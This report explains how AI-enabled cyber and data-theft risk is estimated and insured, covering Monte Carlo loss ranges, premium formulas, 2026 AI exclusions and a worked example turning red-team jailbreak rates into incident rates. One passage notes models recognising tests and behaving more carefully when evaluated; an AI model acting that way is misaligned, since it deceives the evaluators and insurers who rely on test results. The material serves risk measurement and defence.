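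Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has no explicit link between the probability of success and the number of attacking groups. If AI doubled the probability of success and the extra profit then doubled the number of groups, the damage would quadruple. The model includes the second doubling only if the experts think of it when they estimate the number of groups.

### A range two hundred times wide

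The sixth step carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. For each factor, SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range. In each run, the program picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves some correlation between factors, since an expert who thinks defences are poor will tend to give high probabilities throughout. The draws are otherwise independent.

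Across 100,000 draws from the simulated experts, the middle 90% of estimated annual losses for the 2025 models ran from $9 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. For models that solve the hardest tasks, it ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts' distribution had a heavier tail of very high losses.

These ranges are for the average annual damage and don't include variation from year to year, so the chance of losing more than $1.75 billion in a particular year could be well above or below 5%. RMS's ratio for terrorism losses, by contrast, covers only that variation. Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate the total risk where rare, extreme losses matter, and recommend modelling those separately.

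The comparison between columns is less uncertain than the dollar amounts. If there are really 30 criminal groups in the baseline and AI increases the number by the same proportion, every damage figure triples and the ratios stay the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help rank risks and show their direction.

### Three false numbers

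To test whether their review process caught mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one security expert a baseline model in which they had changed three of the twelve probabilities and rewritten the reasons to match. They warned the expert that the model might contain false values, but didn't say which.

| Stage | Original | False value | Expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious software | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
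| Gaining wider access | 70% | 90% | Also "a little high" |
| Gathering data | 90% | 25% | Not "a significant blocker" for attackers |

The researchers conclude that the expert's beliefs were closer to the original value in all three cases. This is clear for the first and third. In the second, the expert gave no number, and a cut of five points would have left the estimate closer to the false value. But the expert had just used "a little high" to mean a cut of 25 points, and the same cut here would give 65%, close to the original.

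The test is evidence that the expert read critically and held similar beliefs to the modellers about these attacks. It doesn't show whether those beliefs are accurate, because the researchers compared the expert's comments with their own estimates, not with the outcomes of real attacks. If the modellers and the expert had learned from the same misleading industry reports, they would still have agreed. The published log also covers only the three false values, so readers can't tell whether the expert, who had been warned, also objected to genuine values.

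The false values were 20 to 65 points away from the originals, but much smaller errors matter when nine stages are multiplied together. Raising the first stage from 50% to 60%, as the expert suggested, would increase the expected damage by a fifth.

Murray and colleagues also compared their baseline with the ransoms that criminals actually received. The baseline implies that the groups in the scenario collect about $20 million a year. Scaled up to all the criminals they assume are collecting ransoms, this becomes $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2024. This is better evidence than the falsification test because the $813 million comes from outside the model. But the comparison checks only the product of the model's factors, so errors in individual factors could cancel, as they can in a hurricane model.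 Ransoms are also only about a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is the cost of recovery, which comes from a survey of companies.

### Can later losses refute the estimates?

Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers are worth publishing even when uncertain, because others can refute them later. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is compatible with almost any outcome. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures barely change, its authors have to review it.

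That is a good reason to publish the numbers, but the wide ranges in the cyber study limit what a later check could show. An average between $30 million and $1.75 billion a year would fit both the estimate for the 2025 models and the one for models that solve the hardest tasks. Ransom payments also fluctuate for other reasons, and Chainalysis reported that they fell by about 36% in 2024. If AI doubled payments, a fall of that size would offset more than half of the increase.

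Even a clear change in losses would be hard to attribute. AI models and crime statistics are changing at the same time, and the scenario models don't include improvements in defence. If damage did not rise, the original estimates might have been too high, or companies might have used AI to protect themselves.

SaferAI hopes to get cleaner evidence by registering predictions before controlled studies that compare people working with and without AI. It also suggests asking companies that see many attacks whether particular stages have become more common or more successful. Murray and colleagues say one of their ransomware models predicts a "substantial" increase in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, large enough for companies that see many attacks to notice. For smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely number of attempts per group rises by only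 a quarter, from 200 to 250 a year, with a 90% range from about 70 to 710.

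## From a test result to a range of incident rates

To price cover for AI agents with test scores in place of the missing claims data, Trout and colleagues sketch a formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and probability is the chance of one per unit of use. The expected loss is the product of severity, probability and exposure. The next two terms adjust for the design of the system and the industry that uses it. The accumulation loading allows for many customers claiming at once.

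Red teaming informs the severity term. Testers try to extract the most sensitive data or trigger the most damaging action, which is supposed to show how bad an incident could get. The probability comes from performance evaluations, which are non-adversarial tests of how the system behaves under the conditions it will be used in. These evaluations would substitute for actuarial tables until there are enough claims to build the tables. Trout and colleagues give two reasons to keep testing even then. Two systems built on one model can fail at very different rates, which an industry-wide table would average together. Tables also describe the past, while Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

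Taking frequency from performance evaluations and severity from red teaming avoids treating an attack success rate as a frequency, but it provides no frequency for deliberate attacks, because a performance evaluation in ordinary conditions contains few attackers or none. The worst loss a red team causes also shows only that losses can be at least that bad, since a real attacker may do better. Even if 400 attempts to steal customer data all fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.75% on the success rate.

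Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a certification standard that includes quarterly performance tests. The company would gain if insurers relied on such tests.

The legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company, as they did with cyber risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reports their objection, argues that a government agency would struggle too, and that even a crude price would make developers face future costs they are inclined to play down. That is a decent defence of insurance as an incentive, but the price may still be wrong. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing out that nuclear insurers rated incidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data, helped by engineers who inspected the plants. However, an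 AI agent may change more between inspections than a reactor does.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that an agent's risk can't be priced from the model's identity alone, because deleting a file may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. They propose pricing the combination of customer, task and logged actions, and only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The researchers set the simulated losses using their own rules, so the result shows how poorly a flat price can fit different customers, but it doesn't show that the new price would match real claims. On real coding sessions, their risk score ranked a riskier session above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

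### Exclusions came before prices

In 2026 many insurers responded to unpriced AI risk by excluding it from coverage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made three exclusions for generative AI available in January. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to adopt these forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

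An insurance marketplace found 4,078 state-level filing records for AI exclusions up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records cover permissions to use an exclusion, not policies that contain one. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that use may stay unknown until policies come up for renewal. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, explains that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate might lose cover for a later claim on the whole job.

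John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as quoted in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Trout and colleagues accept exclusions as a way to correct mispriced cover, but note that an insurer that leaves the market learns nothing about the risk.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, although some are discussing exclusions for cases where one model causes losses at many firms (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). Insurers also offer policies written specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of threat with 26 policies, endorsements and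 exclusions. They note that Munich Re has since 2018 covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. Their comparison covers only what insurers say publicly, not the wording of contracts or what insurers have paid.

Few companies seem to have bought this cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most haven't, though her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI. Xu and colleagues say that no histories of closed claims for AI agents exist yet. The exclusions therefore aren't evidence that pricing from tests fails, but they suggest that many insurers would rather not sell cover they can't price.

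### One assistant and four uncertain factors

A hypothetical retailer has an AI assistant that handles 10 million customer sessions a month and can look up orders. The retailer worries that someone will talk the assistant into revealing another customer's details. Its red team makes 400 attempts and 12 succeed, a success rate of 3% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.2%).

The retailer needs three more numbers that the test did not measure. Its staff think people make between 10 and 1,000 such attempts a month, based on some complaints and a small sample of logs. They think the transfer factor is between 0.1 and 1, meaning that real attackers do at least a tenth as well as the red team and at most equally well. They expect 1% to 20% of successful attempts to harm someone, since many of the details would be out of date or useless to a thief. They are 95% confident in each range.

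Multiplying the four lowest values gives 0.002 incidents a year, and multiplying the four highest gives 125. That exaggerates the uncertainty, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction at once. A common alternative treats each factor as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A 95% range then covers 3.92 standard deviations, so on the log scale:

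variance = (ln(high / low) / 3.92)²

Multiplying independent factors adds their logarithms, so it also adds these variances.

| Factor | 95% range | Middle value | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 120 to 12,000 | 1,200 | 1.38 | 58% |
| Success rate in the test | 1.6% to 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.09 | 4% |
| Transfer factor | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 14% |
| Harm given success | 1% to 20% | 4.5% | 0.58 | 24% |
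| Incidents per year | 0.02 to 10 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 100% |

The middle estimate is about 0.5 incidents a year, or one for every 240 million sessions. The total variance is 2.40, which gives a standard deviation of 1.55, so the 95% range runs from about a twentieth of the middle estimate to about 20 times it.

More red teaming would barely narrow the range. If the team made 40,000 attempts and 1,200 succeeded, the top of the range would fall from 10.2 incidents a year to 10.0. The attempt rate contributes nearly 60% of the variance, and red teaming can't measure it.

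The 4% share covers only sampling error, so it is valid only if the red team's results were graded correctly. The automated grader in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones. If a grader with the same error rates reported 12 successes in the retailer's test, about nine would probably be false alarms, and the true success rate would be about 0.9%, below the range of 1.6% to 5.2%. People can remove the false alarms by reading the 12 transcripts, but to find the missed successes they would have to read the other 388.

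The factors may not be independent either. Attackers probably return to systems where attacks work, so a high transfer factor may go with a high attempt rate. If the logarithms of those two factors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would widen to roughly 0.016 to 15 incidents a year.

### A year of use

Suppose the assistant runs for a year and the retailer records no incidents. If incidents are independent and the true rate is 3 a year, the chance of this result is only 5%, so rates above 3 a year can be excluded at 95% confidence. If the retailer detects only half of all incidents, the upper limit is 6 a year.

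Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the earlier estimate by giving each possible rate a weight in proportion to how well it predicted the outcome:

| What the retailer recorded | Middle estimate | 95% range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data from use yet | 0.5 | 0.02 to 10 | 1.6 |
| No incidents, all detected | 0.22 | 0.016 to 1.6 | 0.37 |
| No incidents, half detected | 0.28 | 0.018 to 2.4 | 0.52 |
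| One incident, all detected | 0.67 | 0.08 to 3.0 | 0.90 |

The average starts at three times the middle estimate because a small chance of a very high rate raises it a lot. A year without incidents makes those high rates implausible, so the average falls by more than three-quarters while the middle estimate only halves. Even a year with one incident lowers the average.

A clean year does little to confirm the original estimate, under which it already had a 54% chance. If incidents always arrive 50 at a time, perhaps because one person runs a script, a clean year rules out only rates above three such episodes, or 150 incidents, a year.

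### What the insurer should charge

An insurer needs the average incident rate, not the middle estimate. Suppose each incident costs $50,000. Public databases rarely give costs per incident, so Trout and colleagues would take them from private claims and from similar incidents without AI. At the average of 1.6 incidents a year, the expected loss is about $80,000. With an accumulation loading of 1.5, a profit margin of 20% and no other adjustments, the premium is about $150,000. An insurer that used the middle estimate would charge about $46,000 and lose money over time.

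After a year with no incidents, in which any incident would have been detected, the same formula gives a price of about $35,000. One year of reliable incident records would therefore change the price far more than 39,600 extra test attacks would, as long as the assistant and its attackers had stayed the same.

The loading of 1.5 needs a separate estimate. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 similar businesses whose assistants all run on the same model. Claims average $80,000 per business in a normal year, but each year there is a 2% chance that a fault in the model raises the average to $2 million. The average across all years is then about $118,000, roughly 1.5 times the normal figure.

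That loading covers the average but not the bad year, when the insurer would owe $2 billion after collecting $150 million in premiums. Selling more policies wouldn't help. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches a floor:

variance → q × (1 − q) × (average claim in a bad year − average claim in a normal year)²

Here q is the chance of a bad year. With q = 2%, the standard deviation never falls below about $270,000 per policy, more than twice the average claim. It would also take a long time to detect a mistake in q from claims, since even at 2% there is an 82% chance of going ten years without a bad year.

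Trout and colleagues think accumulation from AI is currently low or manageable, but expect that to change quickly. They recommend excluding losses that start in the underlying model, and report that insurers also keep policy limits low. A limit of $500,000 per business would cut the cost of the bad year to $500 million at most, which is still more than three years of premiums. The exclusion would be hard to apply, because a claims adjuster would have to work out whether the model or the customer's software caused the loss, perhaps by rerunning the prompts on the model alone, and would need detailed logs to do it.

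### Fixing the threat model and counting attempts

The retailer can narrow its range by first defining what it is counting. This requires what Chouldechova and colleagues call a threat model, which covers goals, conditions and success. For example, a stranger with an ordinary account and no inside knowledge might have one conversation in which to obtain another customer's address. The test and the logs must also use the same unit. If the red team counts conversations but the logs record individual messages, and attackers send ten messages per conversation, the incident estimate will be ten times too high.

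The rule for judging success matters just as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent unchanged requests to a model many times. Every request appeared to succeed when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but just half did when another model evaluated the answers.

A threat model can't include a failure that nobody has thought of. For example, the retailer's estimate leaves out an assistant that emails customer records to the wrong person with no attacker involved. The retailer can add an ordinary failure like this to its list after the first complaint, but the first case of a catastrophic failure may be the one that the estimate was meant to give people warning of.

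The next step is to count attempts, since their number is the largest source of uncertainty. If there are 100 a month among 10 million sessions, a random sample of 100,000 sessions will contain about one. The retailer could instead run a classifier over every session. If it catches all 100 attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions, it will produce about 10,100 flags. Staff who read 1,000 of these at random would find about ten real attempts, enough to put the monthly total between roughly 50 and 190. The estimated range for incidents would then narrow from 0.02–10 a year to about 0.06–3.8 a year.

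Reading 1,000 flagged sessions therefore improves the estimate far more than running 39,600 further attacks. However, the count omits attempts that the classifier misses, and attempts by skilled attackers are the most likely to be missed. The count also has to cover several kinds of attack, because attackers who meet a strong defence may switch to another kind, as terrorists do. For an attack that one capable group might try once in a decade, a year of logs will usually contain no attempts, so the attempt rate again depends on expert judgement.

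### Calibrating on minor failures

With about 1,200 attempts a year, the middle values imply only 11 successful thefts of customer details, too few to measure the transfer factor. The retailer can measure it on a more common kind of misuse, such as talking the assistant into an unauthorised discount. If customers try this 20,000 times a month and succeed 800 times, or 4%, while the red team succeeded 10% of the time, the transfer factor is 0.4. With 800 successes, its sampling error is small.

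If two other minor failures give factors of 0.2 and 0.8, the retailer might use 0.2 to 0.8 for data theft as well. Hurricane modellers similarly use claims to correct engineering estimates, and both methods are weak at the extremes. Data thieves are different people from the bargain hunters who try for discounts, and a professional thief may be better than the red team. In that case the transfer factor is above 1, outside the original range of 0.1 to 1.

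The factor can also exceed 1 if the model recognises tests. If the red team succeeds only 3% of the time because the assistant has noticed the test, and real thieves succeed 9% of the time, the factor is 3. Minor failures may not reveal this, because a test about discounts looks like ordinary shopping, while an elaborate test of data theft may look like a test, as OpenAI's scheming tests did to GPT-5.2. The model could therefore behave naturally in the first and carefully in the second.

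The harm factor, which accounts for a quarter of the variance, is harder to estimate more precisely. At 11 successes a year and a 4.5% chance of harm, the retailer would wait about two years on average for its first harmful case. It could follow up every successful theft to see what the attacker did with the data, or use records of what happens after ordinary data breaches.

### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

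Suppose the retailer is about to install a new version of the assistant, and the red team now succeeds in 6 of 400 attempts instead of 12. If the retailer forecasts that incidents will halve, it should publish the forecast before release and later check whether it was more accurate than the no-change baseline.

This comparison is nearly useless for data theft. A year without a theft would favour a rate of 0.25 a year over a rate of 0.5 by only 1.3 to one, and it would take 12 such years to favour it by 20 to one. For discounts, a month is enough to test the forecast. If the forecast is 400 successes, the no-change baseline is 800 and the outcome is 500, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.25 and the baseline by a factor of 1.6. The retailer can then put some trust in the red team's results as a guide to changes in minor failures.

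A run of good forecasts would also give some protection against a version that has only become better at spotting tests. With such a version, discounts in real use would stay near 800, and the forecast would be less accurate than the baseline. This protection works only if the model's awareness of being tested affects minor failures too.

A good record of forecasting minor failures is weak evidence about correlated ones. The retailer could predict discounts accurately every month for years until the company that supplies the model ships a faulty update. If an insurer had 1,000 such customers, all with excellent forecasting records, it would then have a very large loss because the same update would affect them all.

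### When attackers or models change

All these estimates go out of date quickly. Suppose somebody posts a working attack on the assistant online, and 2,000 people a month try it with a 20% success rate. If each success has a 4.5% chance of causing harm, the retailer would have about 18 incidents a month instead of the one every two years it had expected. Trout and colleagues favour frequent retesting, for instance every quarter, but by the end of a quarter there would have been more than 50 incidents. A daily count of attempts would give an earlier warning.

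When the model changes, the retailer can at first keep its figures for attempts and for harm given success, because they depend mostly on the attackers and the data they steal. It needs to measure the success rate and the transfer factor again. The clean year was evidence about the old version, so the limit of 3 incidents a year no longer holds, and the $35,000 premium based on it is too low.

An insurer may need to do this for many customers on the same day, since one provider's update can change all their assistants. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers arrange with model providers to learn which version each customer is using. The insurer would then know how many of its policies a bad update could affect, but it would still have to guess how often bad updates will happen.
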